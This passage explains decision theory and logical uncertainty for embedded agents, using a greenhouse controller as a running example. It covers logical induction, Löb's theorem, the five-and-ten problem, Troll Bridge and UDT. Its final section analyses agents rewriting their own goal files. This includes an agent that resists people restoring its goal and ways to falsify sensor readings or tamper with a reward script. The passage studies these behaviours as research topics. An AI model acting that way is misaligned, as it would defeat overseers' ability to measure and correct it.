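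If some trader could exploit the market, it would still do so with a large enough budget, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains. All the other traders together can cost the firm at most $2, the sum of b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. But the first part sets the prices against the firm so that it can never gain more than $1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

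### Beliefs that run ahead of proof

Most of the other results follow the same pattern. If the market lacked some desirable property, a trader could make an unlimited profit. For example, every price converges to a limit. If the price of open kept swinging from below 0.40 to above 0.60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability and give probability 1 to every theorem.

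A program could resolve this kind of uncertainty by waiting for proofs, but a logical inductor doesn't have to wait. Suppose a slow routine in the controller's code always returns 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to prove it for a given input n is to run the routine, which takes far longer than n days. For all large enough n, the inductor still gives the claim about input n a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking enough of the earlier ones.

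The same result applies to a controller reasoning about its own code. If an efficient program can generate a series of true and provable claims about what the controller will do, the market learns to assign them probabilities near 1 before anyone has run the code.

### Sentences about their own prices

For any fraction p between 0 and 1, a construction like the recursion theorem's gives a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. If p is 0.8, a share of χₙ is worth $1 when its price is below 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so no price is exactly right, just as no forecast was correct for the contrary program.

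Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p, which is 0.8 here. If the price stayed well below 0.8, traders would keep buying shares that were about to pay $1, and if it stayed well above, they would keep selling shares that were about to pay nothing. The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. The market is wrong about each individual sentence, in the sense that a share priced at about 80 cents pays either $1 or nothing. But if the proportion of true sentences converges, it converges to 80%, so no efficient trader can detect a bias. This is like Kusum's result that a predictor with a reflective oracle stays calibrated even on a sequence designed to contradict it, except that a logical inductor is computable.

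This is possible because traders' orders must change continuously with the price. If traders could buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at 0.8 or above, no price would balance the market, for the same reason that a reflective oracle couldn't exist without randomizing. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the requirement as letting traders see prices with only finite precision.

A logical inductor also learns its own current prices. Let φₙ be any efficiently written sequence of sentences, and a and b two fractions. For margins δₙ and εₙ that shrink to zero:

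- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b by more than δₙ, the inductor gives "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b" a probability above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside that range by more than δₙ, the inductor gives the same sentence a probability below εₙ.

The theorem doesn't cover prices within δₙ of a or b. The price of χₙ ends up in this gap, so the theorem doesn't produce a contradiction.

### Trust in later beliefs

A planner that stops to think should expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones, but it should not be able to predict which way they will move. If it expects to raise a probability tomorrow, it should raise it today. If it thinks its later probability of opening the vent is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, its present probability should be 0.7. Logical inductors satisfy this condition in the limit. As n grows, the probability an inductor assigns to φₙ on day n approaches the probability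 it then expects to assign to φₙ on a later day f(n).

By a further theorem, the inductor trusts its own later probabilities. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least about p. It can expect the vent to stay shut and still accept that the vent probably opens if a longer calculation makes the inductor 95% confident that it does. Formal proof systems cannot trust their own proofs this fully, because of Löb's theorem.

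A planner should not trust its later beliefs without exception. Let φ be the sentence that φ's own price next week will be below 0.5. If the planner learns that next week's price will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false rather than give it a probability of 0.5. The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually over a small range of prices. If the inductor learns only that next week's price will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of about 0.5. It can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still correct them on paradoxical sentences like φ.

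### An earlier answer that could not be computed

Three years before *Logical Induction*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues had found a probabilistic way around the same paradoxes, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own truth, because one could then write a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. Christiano and his co-authors asked whether a language could instead describe its own probabilities. Their reflection principle requires that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

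```
if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1
```

The earlier sentence, which is true exactly when its own probability is below p, must have probability exactly p. If its probability were below p, the principle would make P assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to the sentence, which is a contradiction. If its probability were above p, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 0 to the sentence, which is also a contradiction. P can't assign probability 1 to the claim that the probability equals p, because the principle covers only ranges with some width. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a coherent P satisfying the principle exists, and reflective oracles exist for much the same reason.

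The reflection principle is neater than the result for logical inductors because it has no shrinking margins. But P is a finished set of beliefs that already gives every theorem probability 1, so no program can compute it, and it doesn't describe how a reasoner would arrive at those beliefs. A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version of the principle at each stage of a calculation that a computer could in principle carry out.

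### What the guarantees leave out

The logical induction algorithm is impractical because it finds prices by brute force. If the traders cared about only 20 sentences and the algorithm tried every price in whole cents, there would be 101²⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use, and compare them to Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but has inspired methods that work.

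Even with a faster algorithm, no program could calculate how long an inductor takes to become accurate. Suppose one could. For every theorem φ and margin ε, it would compute a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the price falls below 1 − ε after the computed day. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, because an inductor never becomes certain of a sentence it can't prove, and the check finds a low price once ε is small enough. This procedure would decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem, which no program can do.

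The criterion also places no limits on early beliefs. A logical inductor whose prices are changed on any finite number of days is still a logical inductor, because the changes can't give a trader unlimited profit. An inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for the first million days. The greenhouse's hundred hours could easily be over before any of the guarantees took effect.

This is especially harmful to an agent that acts on its prior, as updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends. Suppose the market's first price for "opening the vent at night costs no good hours" is 0.99, for no reason. An agent that uses current prices will stop opening the vent at night once the price falls, but one that judges every policy by its first prices may keep opening it even after proving that the greenhouse freezes. Demski and colleagues call judgements made from such an initial state "basically arbitrary".

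Finally, a logical inductor spends its time on every sentence that any trader bets on, and the planner can't direct it to hour 50. So the planner can't learn from it whether another hour of simulation would be worth the heat.

### Making each change of mind a Bayesian update

Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent that recovers from a bad start by treating the results of its own thinking as evidence, much as it would treat thermometer readings. Such an agent needs a list of the things it might come to believe and a probability for each. Logical induction doesn't supply these, partly because a sentence that describes every price on a given day is much longer than any sentence the market has priced by then.

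Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe from his unpublished work, starts with a logical inductor and leaves its prices for short sentences nearly unchanged, apart from some rounding. It then gives probabilities to long sentences of the form "tomorrow's price list will be Q". These must satisfy

```
P(φ) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q(φ)   over all possible lists Q
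```

where P(φ) is today's price and Q(φ) is the price of φ on list Q. Suppose the price of open is 0.70 today, and tomorrow's list will put it at either 0.90 or 0.40. If the first list has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, the equation holds, because 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70. When tomorrow comes and the price is 0.90, the agent can treat the change as an ordinary Bayesian update on having seen the first list.

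The equation also has a useless solution, in which the agent gives probability 1 to tomorrow's list being the same as today's. The equation then holds, but the agent gave probability 0 to every price change that actually happens. Demski and colleagues conclude that long sentences need further rules. One candidate, from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general claim should believe each instance of it just as strongly, however long the instance is. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some set of such rules would let UDT work with logical uncertainty, but as of 2025 they had no proof.

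Eisenstat has also built a computable prior that is Bayesian from the beginning. *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains the problem this prior solves. If a computable Bayesian reasoner updates only on each theorem it is shown, someone who chooses the order of the theorems can push its beliefs up and down as far and as often as they like, using only true statements. Eisenstat's prior models the sentences as the output of a process that draws them one at a time, at random, from a fixed distribution and rejects any that contradict earlier ones. The reasoner updates on the fact that the process produced this sentence at this position, which carries more information than the sentence alone.

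If the distribution gives "open" and its negation a probability of 0.01 each, the reasoner's probability for "open" stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until the question is settled, because either sentence could come next. Its beliefs also converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. This prevents the manipulation, but the proof doesn't show that such a reasoner recognizes patterns before deduction confirms them, which is the main attraction of logical induction.

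### Judging decisions instead of sentences

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer take a different approach in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of decisions rather than having to assign a probability to every sentence. For each decision, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. Efficiently computable hypotheses compete to guide its choices, each recommending an option and promising a reward.

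The theory requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, unless the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions. Suppose the controller expects a reward of 0.6 from keeping the vent shut, and a hypothesis predicts 0.9 for opening it on sunny mornings. The controller has to try this. It can go back to keeping the vent shut if the tests yield 0.3, but it can't keep settling for 0.6 if they yield 0.9.

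Agents that meet these demands learn to value a bet on an unpredictable digit of π at its average payoff, as a logical inductor would. They suit the planner better in one respect, because "simulate for another hour" can be one of the options, with the heat counted in its reward. But the agent learns only from the option it takes, so it has to keep experimenting. That is reasonable when deciding about the vent on a mild day, but not when one bad experiment could destroy the greenhouse, since a hypothesis can predict a high reward for that experiment too.

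### Estimates from arguments

Heuristic estimators address the complaint that a logical inductor can't concentrate on one question. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed them in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and use those arguments to make a best guess at the quantity. It would treat two parts of a calculation as independent unless an argument connected them.

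Suppose the code opens the vent only if a temperature check and a humidity check both succeed. The first succeeds on 80% of the weather files and the second on 50%. With no other information, the estimated probability that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If we then learn that the humidity check succeeds only when the temperature check does, the estimate rises to 0.5. A new argument can overturn a heuristic estimate in this way, but it can't overturn a valid proof.

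This is closer to how the planner might reason about hour 50, since it could read its code, find the few facts that matter most and stop. The difficulty is to say what makes an estimator good. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues propose that it should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of a quantity Y from arguments π, then

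```
G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0
```

An estimator that violated this condition could predict that its own estimate was too high or too low. The condition resembles the rule that a logical inductor can't predict which way its prices will move, but it applies to each estimate as soon as the estimator makes it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues explore several stronger versions but run into obstacles with each, and heuristic estimators still lack a general algorithm that behaves as they want. Their goal is an estimator whose guarantees arrive in time to be useful, since logical induction has a complete algorithm but its guarantees may arrive too late.

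## How can a program compare actions when its code fixes which one it takes?

Even a perfect estimate of what the planner will do at hour 50 doesn't tell it what it should do. To choose, the planner needs counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if it took each action, including the ones it won't take. Knowing itself better can make these harder to get. Suppose the planner works out from its code that it will keep the vent shut. It then gives opening the vent a probability of 0, and the usual formula for the chance of a good hour if it opens the vent becomes

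```
P(good | open) = P(good and open) / P(open) = 0/0
```

A logically omniscient reasoner that knows its own code always knows which action it will take, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that a more limited reasoner can know this too.

The planner could instead try to prove what follows from "the planner opens the vent". But in ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. If the planner keeps the vent shut, the statement "if the planner opens the vent, the tomatoes turn to gold" is true. A program that can prove it won't take an action can therefore prove any claim about the consequences of taking it.

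### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, where more money is better and nothing else matters. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

```
A():  spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
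      with x and y chosen from 0, 5 and 10
      if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
      otherwise return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect it to find only the sensible sentence, with x = 5 and y = 10, and so take the $10. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

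### Löb's theorem

□P means "P is provable" in some fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). *A primer on provability logic* introduces the logic of this symbol. Löb's theorem says that if the system proves □P → P ("if P is provable then P is true"), it also proves P.

The proof starts from a self-referential sentence, built with the same trick as a quine:

1. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
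2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. The system can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable. Putting these together, it proves P. The system can follow this whole argument, so it proves □L → □P.
3. We assumed that the system proves □P → P, so it also proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is just what L states, so the system has proved L.
5. Having proved L, the system can prove □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

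*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* applies the theorem to the sentence "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". Because 2 + 2 = 5 is false, that sentence is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 2 + 2 = 5, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The theorem also makes it hard for a program to trust a successor that relies on proofs.

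### How the agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 the universe pays 5, and if the agent takes 10 the universe pays 0".

1. Suppose P is provable, and the search is long enough to find a proof.
2. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so x > y and the agent takes 5.
3. The universe then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well, like the sentence about the golden tomatoes.
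5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, since it involves nothing more than reading two short programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, and P is true of this agent and this universe. The mistake is in the agent's code, which treats "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as a description of what would happen if the agent took the $10, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

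More thinking doesn't help either, because the agent has no false belief to correct. An agent that gives up early takes the $10 by default, and one that searches longer finds the spurious proof. The second agent also gets no feedback, because it never tries the $10.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 may find it strange to imagine taking the $5, and may even think "I'd have to be blind!" But they still expect to get less money that way, so the strange thought doesn't lead them to a worse choice. The formal agent instead has an absurd belief about the better action, taking the $10.

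The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes $5 when it finds a proof and $10 when it doesn't. A less contrived agent would look for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and take the action that the proof shows to pay more. In this universe, it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this method can fail. If the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the genuine proof has to include that calculation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof can skip it, because it only has to show that the agent doesn't take the $10. In a complicated world, the shortest proof may well be the spurious one.

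### Playing chicken with the universe

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev describes a remedy that he developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent can consult an oracle that reports whether a formal system S proves a given sentence. It follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u".
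3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is called playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. Suppose S proved the spurious sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". From the universe's code, S also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". U() can't equal both 0 and 10, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. By step 1 the agent would then take it, and S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it doesn't prove the spurious sentence, and the agent takes the $10.

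The agent's action is still fixed by its code, and a stronger system could prove what it is. The chicken rule only prevents the system the agent reasons with from proving it. The oracle needed for this is a strong assumption, because it must rule out proofs of every length. An earlier version searched up to a length limit instead, but Slepnev complains that nothing in the universe's code determines what the limit should be.

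### What the search order can do

The chicken rule looks like a trick, which raises the question of whether a well-designed search could do without it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studied agents that use a similar oracle and test the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order. The agent stores the first payoff it can prove for each action, then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

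If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove that the action has any payoff, so it stores whichever payoff it tests first. Suppose it tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. A proof that it doesn't take the $10 would make it store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so take the $5. Because the agent can prove that such a proof would have this effect, it proves by Löb's theorem that it won't take the $10, and it takes the $5.

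Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the payoff that it tests first for each action. Applied to the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the $10 bill, the theorem gives these results:

| Tested first for the $5 bill | Tested first for the $10 bill | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

Starting with 0 for both bills works only by luck. If the universe swapped the payoffs, so that taking the $10 bill paid 5 and taking the $5 bill paid 10, the same agent would still take the $10 bill. The only orders that guarantee the best action, whatever the payoffs, begin every search with the best possible payoff or a higher one. This amounts to playing chicken, since a proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible.

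So for this class of agents, there is no alternative to the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule is also harder to apply to probabilities, because an agent that must take any action with probability 0 may assign that action an infinitesimal probability instead.

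### Exploring, and never being certain

No real planner is certain of its next action, if only because its hardware can fail, but this uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious reasoning for that case. And a little uncertainty about the action makes the conditional probability well defined, but not necessarily sensible.

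Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably also do many harmful things. So it expects going right to end badly, and goes left. If that is its only reason, its reasoning is flawed, because the right path may be fine.

The same difficulty affects Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI. Its prior never gives a finite history of actions and percepts probability 0, so the agent never divides by zero. But suppose the planner had such a prior and gave opening the vent a probability of one in a million, with nine-tenths of that coming from worlds where condensation has corrupted its code. Its estimate of what happens if it opens the vent would mostly be an estimate of what happens when its code is corrupted. Wyeth leaves open how the agent behaves when learning pushes an action's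 probability very close to zero.

A more reliable method is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε, so that its expectations about each action come from experience. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Exploration lets an agent learn what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go well, because the interviewer can't predict it or may forgive a one-off, but an agent with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

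Copies of the agent cause a related problem. Suppose two copies repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate. Both normally cooperate, and each explores independently in 1% of rounds. A copy that defects while exploring almost always meets a cooperating partner and gets 3. Both copies learn that defecting gets more, so both switch, and from then on they usually get 1. They would learn that cooperating is better if they explored in the same rounds and in the same way, but as Slepnev remarks in a discussion of a similar proposal, correlated randomness isn't very realistic in such problems.

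### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents a harder test, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which PA proves the highest payoff, so spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind don't easily mislead it. It can always prove that staying is worth 0. It then reasons as follows:

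1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Given its code, it does this only if PA has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for the same crossing, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

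The agent stays where it is, which is understandable because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent. But the agent is oddly certain that the bridge would blow up, when one would expect it to be unsure.

In the probabilistic version, the agent maximizes expected payoff, except that it plays chicken by taking any action to which it gives probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this exception. If the agent thought there was a 99% chance that the bridge would hold, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it should cross. But suppose it can prove that crossing yields −10. Its expected payoff from crossing is then −10, so it would cross only because of the exception, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, this reasoning gives a proof that crossing yields −10, so the agent doesn't cross. The argument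 works just as well if the payoff from an explosion is −0.000001, so the agent's refusal doesn't come from weighing a risk.

Exploration doesn't solve the agent's problem. In the version for an exploring agent, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random, since that isn't crossing for a good reason, and a similar proof works. *Troll Bridge* adds that an exploring agent based on logical induction could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. This last claim is less certain because the post omits the proof, and Löb's theorem in its usual form is about everything a system can prove, not what a limited search has found by a certain day. There is a version for proofs of limited length, but whether the argument still works depends on the limits.

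The argument does not apply to an agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs. Such an agent may still fail to cross if its first attempts are exploratory and end in explosions, but if its prior is optimistic enough, it crosses from the start and keeps crossing.

### Is staying put a mistake?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane when put differently. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge would blow up and it had better not cross.

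The post's author replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so the player rejects the winning move. The commenter answered that this can be reasonable for someone who does have bad days. The author agreed, but maintained that it is crazy to call a move bad because you would play badly after it when your only reason to expect bad play is that you made a bad move.

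The dispute is whether the agent has an independent reason to think that crossing is dumb. The agent that acts only on proofs arguably does. It can't prove that the bridge is safe, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong with its logic, and the cautious answer seems correct. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it is supposed to take good gambles. It is certain of the explosion only because it has proved that it would be certain. The objection to the chicken rule therefore still applies, but only to agents meant to act under uncertainty.

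Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for an observer but not for the agent itself. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. But while the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause.

### Causes, evidence and copies

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by changing the action and whatever it causes, and leaving everything else as it is. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence and evaluates it by what the world is probably like given that evidence. Agents that search for proofs behave much like evidential ones, since they add "I cross" to what they know and derive what follows. *Troll Bridge* compares its agent to a person in a standard puzzle who believes that a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking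 itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion.

Causal decision theory can compare taking five dollars with taking ten. It sets the agent's output to each option in turn and calculates the payoff, treating the decision as if nothing had caused it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, compares this to dualist theories of free will. To use this method, an embedded program would have to find the part of the world that counts as its decision, and there may be more than one.

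Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem is a program that runs the agent twice. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with another box that always contains $1,000. After the first run, the program puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent chose only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The second run carries out the choice. A causal agent treats the first run as a fact about the past, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The chicken-playing agent can prove from the universe's code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the opaque box.

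### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai turned this reasoning into a general rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent is a program that has access to its own source code and models the world as a larger program that runs it, perhaps in several places. Given the input it has received, the agent calculates what would follow if its code returned one output instead of another. It counts the effects everywhere that code runs, including in accurate predictions of the agent.

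Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent judges each option by its prior beliefs, before conditioning on what it has observed. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, the original version, UDT 1.0, responds to an observation o with the action

```
π*(o) = argmax E(u | π*(o) = a)   over all available actions a
```

where π* is the agent's own policy, u is the utility and E is the expected value under the prior.

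Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, since paying can now only lose it $10. UDT pays because, under its prior, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45.

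A UDT agent still uses evidence in some cases. In a variation, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent disregards them and pays.

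UDT 1.0 has a flaw that Dai noticed in 2010. Suppose an experimenter offers the agent a red button and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time, and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the agent's prior probability that it presses green on the other occasion. If the agent treats the two choices as independent, green is worth 10q and red 5(1 − q). With q = 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4, so the agent presses red. It can do this both times and end up with $5 instead of $10.

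Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

```
π* = argmax E(u | π* = π)   over all policies π
```

Of the four policies here, pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and the two mixed policies pay nothing, so UDT 1.1 presses green twice. The drawback is the number of policies, which reaches 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, with two actions and 100 possible observations.

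Both formulas still have the original difficulty because they condition on a statement about the agent's own policy. If the agent already knows its policy, every alternative again has probability 0. Demski and colleagues say that the condition is neither a contradiction nor a tautology as long as the agent doesn't know the details of its policy. UDT specifies which "if" the agent should consider, but Dai left working out what follows from it to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that Dai doesn't explain precisely how this subroutine works.

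### No agreed account

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, has the same gap. Its guiding question is "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this requires supposing that a mathematical function returns a different output from the one it does return, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such an impossible supposition. They acknowledge this as the theory's main open question.

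There is still no generally accepted account of counterfactuals about one's own action. Demski and colleagues' UDT for logically uncertain agents was only a conjecture in 2025, and people were still proposing new definitions in 2026. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) criticizes the standard treatment of counterfactuals as opaque and redefines functional decision theory as a search over programs, given a computable representation of the environment.

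Searching over programs removes the impossible supposition, because a different program could run in the agent's place. The greenhouse's designers compared the thermostat with the planner in the same way. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar substitution and agrees that it evaluates policies correctly when the payoff depends only on what the agent does. But like the designers' method, it needs someone to mark the agent's place in the world beforehand. Benson-Tilsen studied the more troublesome proofs because they are closer to how an agent might recognize copies of itself.

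## When would a program change its own goal or falsify its own score?

The actions the planner compares include edits to its own files. For example, it could replace the target range in its goal file with a rule that counts every hour as good. Whether it would do so depends on which goal it uses to score the edit and whether it predicts how the edit will change its later behaviour.

Suppose the controller keeps the air in range for 90 hours if it leaves the goal file alone. If it edits the file, every action is equally good under the new rule, so it has no reason to work the heater and the vent, and the air stays in range for only 40 hours. This history scores 40 under the old rule and 100 under the new one.

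### Three ways to value an edit

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose every action has two parts: something it does to the world, and the goal it will have from the next step on. They compare three ways of valuing such an action:

```
hedonistic:  Q(aₜ) = E_same   [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]
ignorant:    Q(aₜ) = E_same   [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) ]
realistic:   Q(aₜ) = E_edited [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) ]
```

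uₜ is the agent's goal at step t, hₖ is the history up to step k, and each sum runs over all steps k from t onwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. E_same is the expected value if the agent's current policy chooses all later actions. E_edited is the expected value if each later action comes from whatever policy the edits have installed by then.

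In the greenhouse, a good hour scores 1 and any other hour scores 0. The sum stops at hour 100, and γ is 1 because all hours count equally.

| Agent | Scores later hours by | Expects to behave after the edit | Value of keeping the file | Value of editing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | As before | 90 | 100 | Edits |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As before | 90 | 90 | Indifferent |
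| Realistic | Its present goal | As the new goal dictates | 90 | 40 | Keeps the file |

It is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to change its utility function to one that gives every history the top score, because no other change can score higher. This remains true if the agent foresees how its behaviour will change. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that earns reward through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. After that, it has no reason to play chess. In the worst case, it only tries to survive and to stop people from restoring the old goal.

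The ignorant agent has no reason to rewrite its goal or to protect it, so it might delete the goal file to free disk space. Designers who picture an agent as outside its world typically build it this way, because they leave out how its actions affect the agent itself.

The realistic agent behaves as Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008. He argued that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard similarly argue in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014) that most people avoid addictive drugs because they expect the drugs to change their motives in ways that are bad by their present preferences.

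Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original goal. The proof goes step by step:

1. Suppose the policy at step t picks the best action by the original goal, with edits counted as part of the action.
2. Suppose one available edit would install a policy that acts worse after some observation.
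3. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so this edit has a lower expected score than keeping the original policy.
4. The policy at step t therefore doesn't choose the edit, and the policy at step t + 1 also picks the best action.

The agent can still make harmless edits, such as replacing its code with faster code that does the same thing. It can also install a policy that would act badly in situations it never reaches. Hibbard had proved the weaker result that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which doesn't rule out other optimal policies that make bad edits.

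The model is also self-referential, because a policy assigns an action to every history and each action now includes a choice of the next policy. If every policy could be chosen, there would have to be more policies than there are. Everitt and colleagues avoid this contradiction by having actions pick policies by name, for example by program text, and leaving some policies without names. They show that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

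### Tampering with the evidence

The theorem says nothing about edits to the evidence that a goal relies on. A chess program that never touches its utility function might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win. The greenhouse offers several targets:

| Target | What the controller might do |
|---|---|
| The goal | Rewrite the range in the goal file |
| The sensor | Warm the thermometer with a lamp, or write 20 °C in the log |
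| The reward process | Change a script on another computer that awards it a point for each good hour, or mislead the gardeners who update the script |
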